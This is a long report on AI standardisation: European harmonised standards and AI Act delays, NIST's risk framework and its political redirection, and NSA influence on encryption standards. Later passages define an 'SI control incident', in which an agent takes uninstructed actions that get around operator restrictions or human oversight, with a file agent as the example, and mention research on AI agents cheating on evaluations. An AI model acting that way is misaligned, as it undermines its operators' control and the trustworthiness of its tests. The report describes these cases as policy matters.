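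In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC took what they called exceptional measures to deliver the standards by the fourth quarter of 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, a small group of experts who were already active would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would receive the results "for information and final comments", and the drafts would then go to public enquiry. If the enquiry went well, there would be no formal vote, and the committee would deal with any comments in the next version of the standard.

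The plan would exclude experts outside the small group from drafting and remove national bodies' last opportunity to reject a text. Its treatment of comments is the most serious problem, because a requirement that a commenter identified as weak during the enquiry could still gain legal force and remain uncorrected until a second edition. Smith, in *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, reports "heated debates" among the committee's hundreds of experts over working methods and participation rules, and sees a tension between speed and broad agreement.

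CEN and CENELEC replied that the measure was temporary, that they had consulted the organizations representing consumers, workers, small companies and environmental groups, and that the enquiry remained open to everyone. An open enquiry gives commenters less influence if nobody has to act on their comments before publication.

Some standards are late despite the shortcut. The risk management draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), and the logging draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), reached enquiry only in May 2026. The logging draft's planned publication date is May 30, 2027, five months after the target.

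| Standard | Subject | Latest recorded step |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Citation in the Official Journal, October 14, 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Public enquiry, from May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Public enquiry, from May 28, 2026 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | Public comment in Germany, until October 7, 2026 |

### How the delay helped postpone the law

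In late 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the AI Act. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), the high-risk rules would apply under the proposal only once standards and other support tools were available. A technical committee's pace would then have helped determine when legal protections for fundamental rights took effect.

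Legislators adopted fixed dates instead. Parliament adopted its position on June 16, and the Council made its decision on June 29 (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026). The rules for high-risk uses such as hiring now apply from December 2, 2027, sixteen months later than before. The rules for AI in products that already need a safety assessment, such as medical devices, apply from August 2, 2028, a year later than before. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendment took effect on July 27, 2026.

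The second recital of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists the late standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected. It also cites member states' delays in setting up authorities and assessment arrangements, so the standards don't explain the whole postponement. But JTC 21's slow progress still gave legislators a reason to delay the Act, which the committee has no power to amend. Companies that wanted more time benefited from that slow progress, whether or not they contributed to it.

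One odd result is that EN 18286 now offers companies a presumption that they meet a duty which doesn't yet apply to them.

### Where the value judgments are

The risk management draft looks procedural. CEN and CENELEC define risk by the probability of a harm and its severity. A provider has to identify hazards, including those from reasonably foreseeable misuse, estimate and reduce the risks, and then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The draft requires the provider to set objective criteria for this judgment but "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

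That phrase in the scope leaves the central moral question to the company. Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects 2% of qualified applicants. A provider that has set its limit at 1% must improve the tool before selling it, while one that has set its limit at 3% can sell it immediately. If 50,000 qualified people apply, the second provider's customers wrongly reject 1,000 of them. Both providers could follow the draft, as long as they documented their criteria and had objective grounds for them.

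Commission reviewers will have to reconcile this with their checklist's dislike of arbitrary choices. The checklist also prefers requirements on products to requirements on a company's competence, and the draft has a clause headed "Competence of personnel". (EN 18286 is about companies throughout, but there the Act itself demands a quality management system.)

The drafters have a reasonable defense, since no single accuracy threshold would suit every sector. The Joint Research Centre accepts that a standard can't prescribe thresholds for every system, but it asks for clear rules on how a provider chooses measures and thresholds, and for evidence that the choice was appropriate.

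Still, European product rules often divide the work differently. EU law limits how much nickel jewelry may release onto the skin, to 0.5 micrograms per square centimeter per week for most items, and elected legislators and governments are accountable for that limit. Chemists are responsible for the method laboratories use to measure the release, which is set out in technical standards. For AI, legislators left the acceptable level of risk to the standards process, and the drafters of the standards have passed that decision on to the provider.

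The wording can also narrow what counts as a risk. The Commission's 2025 request included the environment among the public interests that the standards should help to protect, but the risk management draft covers environmental damage only when it can affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights. By this report's definition, that is a partial loss for environmental protection. The drafters may simply have followed the Act, whose risk management rules are about harm to people. But according to the Commission, the Environmental Coalition on Standards, the group with an official role in representing environmental interests, seems to have monitored JTC 21's work without joining the technical discussions. The published draft doesn't show whether more active participation would have changed the clause.

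### ISO/IEC 42001 and the international committee

JTC 21 might have saved years by adopting an existing international standard. The obvious candidate was ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023. It specifies how an organization should set up a management system for AI, with policies, assigned responsibilities, risk assessments and regular reviews. An outside auditor can then certify the organization.

Such a certificate covers the company's process but doesn't limit what its products do. For the AI agent that might delete a folder, an auditor of the management system would ask whether the company had identified the danger, made someone responsible for it and recorded a decision. The company could decide to accept the risk and still pass. A standard that limited behavior might read: "The system shall not delete a user's files without confirmation." A tester would then run the agent and fail it for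 a single unconfirmed deletion, however good the company's records were.

The Commission ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for the Act's quality management requirement because the two had different aims and concepts of risk. The Joint Research Centre explains that international AI standards tend to protect the objectives of the organization using AI, while the Act is meant to protect the people AI affects. If a bank's software unfairly refuses someone a home loan, the bank might risk a lawsuit, while the applicant risks going without a home. ISO/IEC 42001 does also require an assessment of effects on people. EN 18286 has a different purpose from ISO/IEC 42001, but both set requirements for how a company organizes its work.

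ISO and IEC develop their AI standards in a joint committee called SC 42, where each participating country has one vote. European countries vote separately, so together they have many more votes than the United States or China. The committee first met in Beijing in 2018, and its first chair worked for the Chinese company Huawei. The American National Standards Institute runs the secretariat, which organizes the committee's work, and an Irish expert led the early working group on trustworthiness. These posts bring influence over schedules and drafts, but they don't show that any country got the wording it wanted in a particular clause.

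Agreements between the European and international bodies allow CEN and CENELEC to adopt ISO and IEC texts in full. American and Chinese delegations could therefore help write a document that later gained legal force in Europe. In its request, the Commission ruled out any international standard incompatible with the Act's purpose and approach. The decision on ISO/IEC 42001 shows that the Commission was prepared to enforce this condition, although this meant more drafting for a committee that was already late.

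### Who takes part

In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in *Bias Baked In* that 55% of 143 JTC 21 members came from companies or consultancies. The Commission cites a seemingly opposite result from a questionnaire that the committee's inclusiveness task group sent out in March 2025. According to the Commission, it showed that civil society organizations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

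Both findings could be right, because they may classify self-employed consultants differently. In a hypothetical group of 100 experts, 45 work for companies, 12 are self-employed consultants, and 43 come from universities, governments and charities. Counting the consultants as business produces a 57% business majority, while counting them as independent produces a 55% non-business majority. The populations may also differ, since the survey covered experts in the working groups, and those who cared about inclusiveness may have been more likely to answer it.

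Outsiders can't easily check this, because CEN and CENELEC's online platform shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no official figures either. Even a full count of members wouldn't fully show their influence, because an expert whose employer pays for every meeting can do far more than one who reads the drafts in their spare time.

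The Commission's evaluation of the European standards system found that the length of the process, the cost of taking part and a lack of specialist skills made it harder for groups outside industry to contribute. EU grants are meant to offset this. On average, the consumer association ANEC receives €1.37 million a year, the Environmental Coalition on Standards €833,000, ETUC €366,000 and Small Business Standards €1.65 million. This money has to pay for work on every subject the groups deal with, from toys to machinery. The Commission says the grants cover most of the costs.

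The funding has provided real access. ANEC has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups, and it pressed for clear requirements in EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). ETUC has led the inclusiveness task group since the group was created in January 2023. The group meets monthly, has proposed ways to widen participation, and helps produce a newsletter that had about 500 subscribers in early 2026. Smaller organizations such as 5Rights, which campaigns for children's rights online, also take part.

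The Commission defends a large role for industry on the grounds that companies know how AI systems work and are the main users of the finished standards. Corporate Europe Observatory wants rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission objects that such a rule would exclude every company that provides AI systems. This is a good argument against banning people with conflicts of interest, but not against naming their employers. On disclosure, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model.

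### The objection to private lawmaking

The legal complaint also concerns what the committee writes. Article 52 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights permits limits on rights only if the law provides for them and they are necessary and proportionate. The risk management draft has an annex on setting acceptability criteria for "fundamental rights interferences". The annex is informative, meaning it contains guidance but no binding requirements. A private committee is therefore advising private companies on how much interference to accept, and a company that follows the finished standard may get a legal presumption in its favor.

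Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice have made it harder to dismiss harmonised standards as a technical matter. In one, James Elliott Construction, an Irish builder, had sued a supplier over crushed stone that damaged a building. The court ruled in 2016 that the harmonised standard for such stone was part of EU law, so the court could interpret it. It also stressed the Commission's duty to monitor the drafting of standards and check the result. The Commission has since expanded its guidance to officials and moved its citations of standards to the legislative series of the Official Journal.

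The second case began when two nonprofits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused to release the standards, which CEN and its members sell. In 2024 the court ruled that an overriding public interest justified disclosure, because people must be able to read the law.

Corporate Europe Observatory argued that the same principle should give the public access to the drafting of AI standards, and it complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025. The Commission replied that a draft has no legal effect, so the 2024 judgment, which lets the public read the rules, doesn't cover the minutes, agendas and experts' contributions that would show who argued for what. It added that releasing these documents would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially.

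In a letter to the European Commission's president, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho pointed out that the court had not ruled on such documents either way (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026). She closed the inquiry on November 25, 2026, and found no maladministration (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She concluded that the Commission holds the standards bodies accountable and reviews the substance of their work before approving it, but she suggested ways to encourage them to be more open.

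The decision is a fair success for the Commission, but it concerns how well officials supervise the process and doesn't settle whether legislators may leave choices about rights to private bodies. The Commission's best answer is that elected legislators wrote the essential requirements, and that Parliament and national governments can challenge a standard that falls short of them. Such a challenge requires someone in those institutions to notice the problem in a long technical document and be willing to start a dispute over it.

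### The code that bypassed the standards bodies

For the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, the AI Act provides for a different instrument, a code of practice on their makers' duties. Independent experts led the drafting, which the Commission's AI Office organized, and the code appeared in July 2025 after less than a year of work.

CEN and CENELEC thereby lost the first chance to write detailed European rules for frontier models. JTC 21 still deals with such a model when a company builds it into a high-risk product, but the code covers what the developer must do about "systemic" risks, the large-scale dangers from the most powerful models. Like a standard, the code is voluntary, but companies that follow it give up the presumption of conformity, which the Commission notes only harmonised standards bring.

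Changing who wrote the rules did not necessarily produce limits on behavior. The code's eighth commitment, for instance, is about how a company organizes itself. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities that a developer must assign: overseeing systemic risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the management works. The developer must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a "healthy risk culture". An expert from JTC 21 would find much of this familiar. The Commission published the report in October 2026, fifteen months after the code, because developers still needed to know how to interpret the commitment. The report includes a detailed checklist for assigning the four responsibilities.

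## How NIST defines trustworthy AI, and how governments redirect it

In the United States, no law like the AI Act backs NIST's documents, and NIST can't order companies to follow them. Its influence depends on people who need something to cite. A state legislator who wants to reward careful companies has to define "careful". A hospital that buys software needs a contract clause about AI risk, and an auditor needs criteria for assessing a company. Citing NIST's free definitions and guidance can save these people months of work.

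Texas legislators gave voluntary NIST guidance a legal role in the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026. The act bans a short list of practices, such as developing AI with the intent to encourage self-harm, and the state's attorney general can sue for penalties. A company has a defense if it discovered the violation through its own internal review and substantially complies with the "most recent version" of NIST's Generative AI Profile or with another recognized framework. NIST released the profile in July 2024 as a supplement to its main AI framework, which it describes on its *AI Risk Management Framework* page as "intended for voluntary use". Following the profile is still voluntary in Texas, but a company that follows no recognized framework gives up a possible legal defense.

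The phrase "most recent version" also means that NIST can revise the profile and thereby change what companies have to do to qualify for the defense, without a vote by the Texas legislature. Companies that dislike a revision can switch to another recognized framework, which limits NIST's power.

### The AI Risk Management Framework

Congress ordered NIST's main framework, the AI Risk Management Framework, in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. According to NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), the framework's goal is to help organizations that design, develop, deploy or use AI to manage its risks. NIST published a request for information, held three workshops, and took public comments on a concept paper and two drafts. More than 240 organizations contributed over 18 months, according to the introduction to the *AI Risk Management Framework* in NIST's online resource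 center. NIST released version 1.0 on January 26, 2023.

That was fast compared with the European committee, whose logging draft took 26 months just to reach public enquiry. No national members had to vote on NIST's text, though NIST calls its process "consensus-driven". The lack of a vote also makes the framework easy to redirect. NIST belongs to the Commerce Department, so an administration can order a revision without the agreement of any of the 240 organizations.

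The framework divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. For example, a company might want an AI agent to tidy its files. Under "govern", which applies at every stage, the company decides who is responsible for the agent and what rules they follow. Under "map", its staff work out where the agent will run, who depends on the files and what could go wrong. "Measure" includes testing how often the agent deletes the wrong file and tracking its errors after launch. Under "manage", the company decides which risks to deal with first and how, for instance by requiring a person's approval for each deletion or dropping the project.

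NIST also lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. The left column below uses the wording of NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), and the right column gives invented questions about the same agent.

| Characteristic | A question about the file agent |
|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Does it delete the right files, and keep doing so when the folders change? |
| Safe | Could a wrong deletion endanger someone, for example by removing a patient's allergy record? |
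| Secure and resilient | Can an outsider trick it into deleting files, and can the company recover them? |
| Accountable and transparent | Who answers for a deletion, and can users find out that the agent made it? |
| Explainable and interpretable | Can the company find out why the agent chose that file? |
| Privacy-enhanced | Does it open personal documents that it doesn't need? |
| Fair with harmful bias managed | Does it misunderstand people more often when they write in a second language? |

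A company that works through all seven will probably look for problems that an accuracy test would miss, such as the one in the last row. But the list has no separate entries for several behaviors that worry safety researchers, including flattery, deception and failing to ask when unsure. A company could treat deception as a transparency issue, though the list doesn't require it to.

NIST sets no passing score for any of these characteristics and expects organizations to balance them according to how they use the system. For example, a record of every file the agent opened makes the agent more accountable but may expose employees' private documents to whoever reads the log. Like the European risk management standard, NIST lets the company decide how much risk is acceptable.

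### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

President Biden's administration created the US AI Safety Institute within NIST in November 2023, days after Biden signed an executive order on AI safety. The institute's staff were to write guidance on advanced models and test them with the developers' cooperation. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, on his first day back in office.

An early documented change in the institute's priorities came in a research agreement. In March 2025, Will Knight reported in Wired that NIST had sent new terms to members of the institute's consortium, a group of companies, universities and nonprofits that do joint research with NIST. The old terms had listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" among the skills NIST expected of members. NIST dropped all three from the new terms and asked members to prioritize reducing "ideological bias".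 One researcher who worked with the institute told Knight to expect AI that was unfair, discriminatory and unsafe. That prediction goes well beyond the evidence, because the agreement covered only joint research and put no conditions on the models that companies sell.

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed NIST's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". CAISI kept the institute's voluntary agreements with AI companies and its interest in cyber, biological and chemical risks. Lutnick also told it to assess foreign AI systems and to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments.

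The center's name changed again in autumn 2026, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). That name appears in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). (CAISI below means the center under either name.)

In a March 2026 presentation to its advisory committee, NIST (2026) gave CAISI five focus areas: spreading AI through the US economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting the secure deployment of American AI, and protecting it from adversaries. The list does not include safety, fairness or the people an AI system affects. But CAISI's research has changed less than the list suggests. CAISI still tests frontier models and has published work on how AI agents cheat on evaluations. NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, which wrote the risk management framework,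 still puts measuring trustworthiness first among its goals for AI.

### What the White House asked NIST to remove

The White House published its AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025. NIST counts more than 90 recommended actions in the plan, over 25 of which name the agency. One of them, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), is to revise the risk management framework "to eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change".

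The administration's stated reason is free speech. It argues that AI will profoundly affect how Americans educate their children, work and consume media, and that the AI the government buys should reflect truth "rather than social engineering agendas". The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *America’s AI action plan aims to gut regulation and expand manufacturing* (2025) describes a related executive order, in which the administration classed diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) among "destructive" ideologies and said it distorts facts about sex and race.

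A more sympathetic account of this concern, from George Mason University (2025), cites Google's Gemini. In early 2024, Google's efforts to promote diversity led the model to produce historically false pictures, including racially diverse German soldiers from the Nazi era. The account presents the pictures as fairly harmless, but the same kind of flaw as more worrying in a system that people rely on for decisions about someone's life.

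That worry is fair, because trying to correct one bias can introduce another error. But Gemini's pictures failed on accuracy, which the framework already covers under "valid and reliable", and it's hard to see how deleting the word "misinformation" would have prevented them. The plan also calls for CAISI to study whether Chinese models repeat the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. So the administration still wants NIST to measure some kinds of misleading output, under a different name and mostly in foreign products.

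Critics dispute the need for the changes. The Bulletin's article argues that the United States has little red tape to remove compared with the EU. *AI in every home*, an analysis by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, looks at the public comments the White House received before writing the plan. Many organizations called the framework workable and wanted to keep it, and some wanted to make NIST an independent regulator. The analysis adds that the administration gave NIST many of the plan's tasks after the agency had lost staff and money.

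As of early December 2026, NIST doesn't appear to have changed the text. In March it listed a revised framework among its future work, and in August it still described the revision on its website as in progress. The 2023 executive summary remained online with its warnings about risks to "the environment, and the planet". NIST had posted a notice above it naming the subjects the White House wanted removed. A compliance officer who read that notice might well hesitate to base a policy on those parts of the framework, so the request could have an effect before NIST revises the text.

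A literal revision might also change less than either side expects. The framework asks organizations to prioritize workforce diversity, equity and inclusion when they manage AI risks, and NIST would presumably delete that. But "fair with harmful bias managed" contains none of the terms in the request, so all seven characteristics could stay. The Generative AI Profile, which Texas cites, gives misinformation more attention than the framework does, and the plan doesn't say whether NIST should revise the profile too.

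Safety concerns that the administration connects to national security have fared better. The plan says that advanced AI is hard to use in defense because people poorly understand how AI models work. It therefore recommends that DARPA lead a program with CAISI and NSF on interpretability, control and robustness. DARPA, NSF and NIST have since set a joint research agenda called AI Forge.

### "Super intelligence" in federal documents

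On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Federal agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the White House announced an accord with the AI industry at the same time, and that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

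The order changed very little in law. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording unless Congress or an agency amends them. The order borrows its definition from the 2020 act that led to the risk management framework. That definition covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by people. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, notes that the president's science adviser had 60 days to propose a new definition and possible changes to laws, which only Congress can enact. The deadline was November 28.

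The White House says that today's systems far exceed what people imagined when the term "artificial intelligence" came into use, and that "superintelligence" better captures their promise. "It's not artificial, it's super," Trump said in December (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). He has called people who keep using the old term "the enemy". California's governor, Gavin Newsom, responded by ordering state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said that Congress would use "SI" only for a frontier model that has reached, or come close to, "the high bar of super intelligence".

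Lieu's objection is more substantial. Researchers usually use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses the best human minds in almost every field, but the order's definition is broad enough to include a spam filter. In early December, Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to ban superintelligence, and under the order's definition that ban would cover spam filters too. People who want special rules for the most capable systems have lost a useful word for them, at least in federal documents.

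Agencies have mostly complied, but not consistently. Giella found that the State Department's page on Pax Silica, a supply chain initiative, describes it as the department's flagship effort on "Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times. By the day after the order, NIST staff had retitled the agency's main AI page *Super intelligence*, but its menu still listed the "AI Risk Management Framework". If NIST also renames the framework and its profile, lawyers in Texas may have to argue about whether a "Super Intelligence" profile is the most recent version of an "Artificial Intelligence" one.

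### Guidance in progress

NIST is also trying to influence standards before a committee starts work on them. In its "zero drafts" experiment, it takes public comments, writes a preliminary text and offers it to a standards body as a starting point. By March 2026, NIST had released two outlines for comment, one on testing and evaluating AI systems and the other on documenting datasets and models. Full drafts were the next step.

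The experiment could help small organizations, because commenting on an outline takes far less effort than attending years of committee meetings. It could also help the US government, because NIST would write the first draft. NIST presents the project as a response to the Action Plan's call to "vigorously advocate for international AI governance approaches that promote innovation". If the international committee SC 42 turned one of these texts into a standard, CEN and CENELEC could then adopt it for Europe.

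Much of NIST's other new guidance concerns AI agents. CAISI asked the public how to measure and improve their security, received about 400 submissions, and plans to publish guidelines. On November 9, 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft vocabulary of attacks on machine learning systems, focused on agents, and invited comments until December 18. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a May workshop with more than 400 participants. The report covers attacks on AI systems and harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions, so it includes damage an agent causes without any attacker.

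The October 2026 key practices define one such case, the "SI control incident." CAISI wrote the practices with the National Security Agency's Super Intelligence Security Center and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks and infrastructure. An SI control incident occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies (explicit or implicit), controls or security measures the operator imposed to define the task or ensure human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to act.

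Suppose a company tells its file agent to work only in one folder, and the agent gets around the restriction and deletes files in another. That would be a control incident if getting around the restriction counts as a significant action. More damage makes the incident more severe, but the definition sets no minimum. If a hacker had planted the instruction to delete the files, it wouldn't be a control incident, because an adversary directed the action. It is harder to classify an agent that stays in the right folder but misunderstands "old files" and deletes this year's accounts. The agent has broken no explicit rule, so the classification depends on whether the company had an implicit policy against deleting current records. Many failures to "stop and ask" would be arguable in the same way.

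The definition is still useful because companies can't compare their incident records until they agree on what to count. It also shows that CAISI kept working on agents that escape human control after the word "safety" was removed from its name. But the key practices are voluntary, so concern about loss of control will become fully part of the institution's rules only when a law or contract requires companies to act on the definition.

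NIST published another draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on November 24 and opened it for comment until February 22. Uplift is how much better people perform a task with an AI system than without it. Evaluators usually measure it by giving the same task to two groups, only one of which can use the model. If 30 of 100 novices succeed with the model and 20 of 100 succeed without it, the uplift is ten percentage points. But if the group without the model may use a search engine and 28 of them succeed, the uplift shrinks to two points. A company that limits access to its models based on uplift could therefore reach opposite decisions about the same model, depending on what the comparison group was allowed to use.

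## Intelligence agencies and civilian standards, from encryption to AI testing

The National Security Agency (NSA), which helped CAISI write its incident practices, has advised NIST on standards for half a century. The NSA both collects other countries' communications and protects the US government's own, and these two jobs can conflict. A standards body that asks the NSA for help gets rare expertise, but the advice comes from people who may benefit if the standard is weak.

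In June 2026, President Trump gave the NSA the leading role in judging how well frontier AI models can hack. There isn't much evidence yet on how that will go, but two encryption standards from earlier decades show what can happen when NIST relies on the NSA.

### The Data Encryption Standard

In 1972 the National Bureau of Standards (NBS), now NIST, started a project on computer security. Hardly anyone outside military and intelligence organizations knew much about encryption, so NBS asked the NSA to help evaluate candidate algorithms, according to NIST's history of the project, *Data Encryption Standard*. NBS invited the public to submit algorithms in May 1973 and received none that met its criteria. After a second call in August 1974, IBM submitted a cipher that grew out of its work on protecting cash machine transactions. NBS adopted it in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES).

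NBS intended to publish the whole DES algorithm, so its security had to depend only on keeping the key, a string of 56 ones and zeros, secret. DES scrambles a message 64 bits at a time, in 16 rounds. In each round, eight lookup tables called S-boxes each replace six bits with four. Without the S-boxes, an attacker could break the cipher with simple algebra.

During development the NSA recommended several changes, and IBM altered the S-boxes. Walter Tuchman, the main designer of the final version, told a public workshop that he had changed them partly to meet a security requirement he hadn't previously known about. IBM kept some of its design criteria secret at the NSA's request. Critics suspected that the NSA had weakened the S-boxes or built in a "trap door" for reading other people's messages.

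In *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994), Don Coppersmith, who had helped design the S-boxes at IBM, published their previously secret design criteria. He explained that the criteria protected against differential cryptanalysis, an attack that IBM's team knew about by 1974 and that other researchers published only around 1990.

In this attack, someone gets the target's machine to encrypt pairs of messages that differ in a known way. The cipher mixes message bits with key bits using "exclusive or" (⊕), which gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. When the attacker compares the two messages, the key cancels out:

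$$(a \oplus k) \oplus (b \oplus k) = a \oplus b$$

The attacker therefore knows the difference between the two inputs to an S-box without knowing the key. If the S-box usually turns that difference into a particular output difference, the attacker can follow a likely pattern from round to round and eventually deduce the key.

IBM defended against this by making every such pattern unlikely. For any input difference, at most eight of the 32 possible pairs of inputs may give the same output difference, so a pattern survives each S-box it passes through with probability at most 1/4. IBM also connected the S-boxes so that a pattern must pass through at least 1.6 of them per round on average. That makes about 19 over 12 rounds, so the pattern's chance of surviving them all is at most about $(1/4)^{19}$, or roughly one in 275 billion. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, who published the best-known version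 of the attack, estimated that breaking DES this way would take about 160 trillion chosen messages.

It's less clear how much credit the NSA deserves. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's staff report *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978) concluded that the NSA had "indirectly assisted" with the S-boxes and had not tampered with the design. Coppersmith, who admits to strong opinions as one of the designers, says the IBM team already understood the attack. Either way, the changes that critics distrusted made the cipher stronger.

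### What 56 bits bought

The critics were right about the key. According to the Senate report, the NSA convinced IBM that a shorter key was sufficient. A 56-bit key has $2^{56}$ possible values, or about 72 quadrillion. A machine that tries 90 billion keys a second needs

$$\frac{2^{56}}{9 \times 10^{10}} \approx 800{,}000 \text{ seconds} \approx 9.3 \text{ days}$$

to try all of them, and on average it finds the right one in half that time. Each extra bit doubles the work. A 64-bit key would take 256 times as long, which is about six and a half years.

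The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, built such a machine in 1998 for less than $250,000. EFF reported that it searched more than 88 billion keys a second and found the key to a public challenge in 56 hours. Rambus' *DES Key Search*, an account of the machine's design, gives a speed of more than 92 billion. A full search at these speeds would have taken 9.1 to 9.5 days, so EFF was fairly lucky to find the key after trying only about a quarter of the possibilities.

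Experts had argued about this risk before NBS adopted the standard. At a workshop in 1976, NBS officials said searching all the keys would take 17,000 years with their existing equipment. Most participants thought someone could build a special machine for $10 million to $12 million that would search them all in six months to ten years. One scientist predicted that by 1990 a $72 million machine could do it in a day. NBS replied that DES was adequate for its expected life and promised a review every five years. The critics answered that a widely used standard would be very hard to change, and more than two decades later banks still depended on DES.

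The unclassified Senate report doesn't give the NSA's reasons for preferring a shorter key. One obvious possibility is that an agency with a large computing budget benefits from a key that it can find by exhaustive search and others can't.

The secrecy about differential cryptanalysis benefited at least the United States. Coppersmith writes that IBM kept quiet after discussions with the NSA because disclosure would have weakened the country's advantage over others in cryptography. But designers elsewhere went on building ciphers without knowing about the attack. By 1990, researchers had used related methods to break versions of FEAL, a cipher proposed by the Japanese telephone company NTT. DES also remained under suspicion for 17 years because outsiders couldn't check the reasons for its design.

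The NSA gained some influence over research funding in the same period. NSA officials told the NSF they were concerned about certain cryptology grants and suggested the NSA help review such proposals. The NSF agreed because it thought nobody else in the government had the expertise. The Senate committee's staff found that the NSA had not pressed the NSF to refuse grants. They added that vague federal rules on cryptology were themselves discouraging scholarly work.

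### A random number generator with a possible back door

The second case went much worse. Encryption software needs random numbers to make keys, and anyone who can predict those numbers can work out the keys. In 2006 NIST published a standard with four methods of generating random numbers. The NSA had contributed two, including Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual_EC).

Dual_EC uses two fixed points, $P$ and $Q$, on an elliptic curve. Mathematicians have defined a way to multiply such a point by a whole number, and the multiplication is easy to do but practically impossible to undo. The generator keeps a secret number $s$. It uses $sQ$ to produce its output and $sP$ to produce the next secret number. Someone who sees the output can't normally recover $s$. But suppose that whoever chose the points picked a number $e$ and set $P = eQ$. That person can calculate

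$$e(sQ) = s(eQ) = sP$$

and so learn the next secret number and predict everything the generator will produce. (In practice the generator drops 16 bits of each output, so the attacker has to try about 65,000 possibilities, which is trivial for a computer.)

In *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review* (2015), NIST cryptographer John Kelsey gave an unusually frank account of how Dual EC DRBG got into the standard. He said that people had pointed out the possible back door and a slight statistical bias in the output while the standard was still in development. NIST's standards already contained a way to choose the points $P$ and $Q$ that would prove nobody knew $e$, the secret number relating them. As far as Kelsey could tell, nobody had ever used it.

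In August 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed at a cryptography conference how a back door in Dual_EC would work. They did not accuse anyone of planting one. NIST left Dual_EC in the standard for another six years.

In September 2013, news reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, suggested that the NSA had put in the back door deliberately. NIST advised everyone to stop using Dual_EC and reopened the standard for comment. It dropped Dual_EC from a draft revision in April 2014, but the formal removal was still under way when Kelsey spoke in early 2015. Nobody has publicly produced the number $e$, so the back door remains an allegation, but Kelsey described what happened as an attack on NIST.

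Kelsey's explanation was partly that NIST's staff lacked expertise in elliptic curves and relied on the NSA for it. The small committee editing the standard played down outside criticism, and one of its members championed Dual_EC. Some companies had already built products with it, and the committee wanted those products to comply. NIST had also kept poor records, and the published standard named its NSA coauthors only in the acknowledgments.

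NIST then asked its outside advisers, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, to investigate with help from a panel of experts that included the cryptographer Ron Rivest and Vint Cerf of Google. The committee's report, *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), recommended more openness, more technical staff and, where appropriate, public competitions. Its key recommendation was that NIST may ask the NSA for advice but must be able to assess it and "reject it when warranted."

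On its page about the review, NIST says a 2002 law directs it to consult other agencies, including the NSA, on security standards. The advisers urged NIST's leaders to request changes to this requirement wherever it hindered independent work. NIST promised to name NSA coauthors, publicly answer every public comment and submit NSA algorithms to public analysis before adopting them. Kelsey thought these procedures would mostly not be enough without more independent cryptographers and a change of culture at NIST.

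### The open competition

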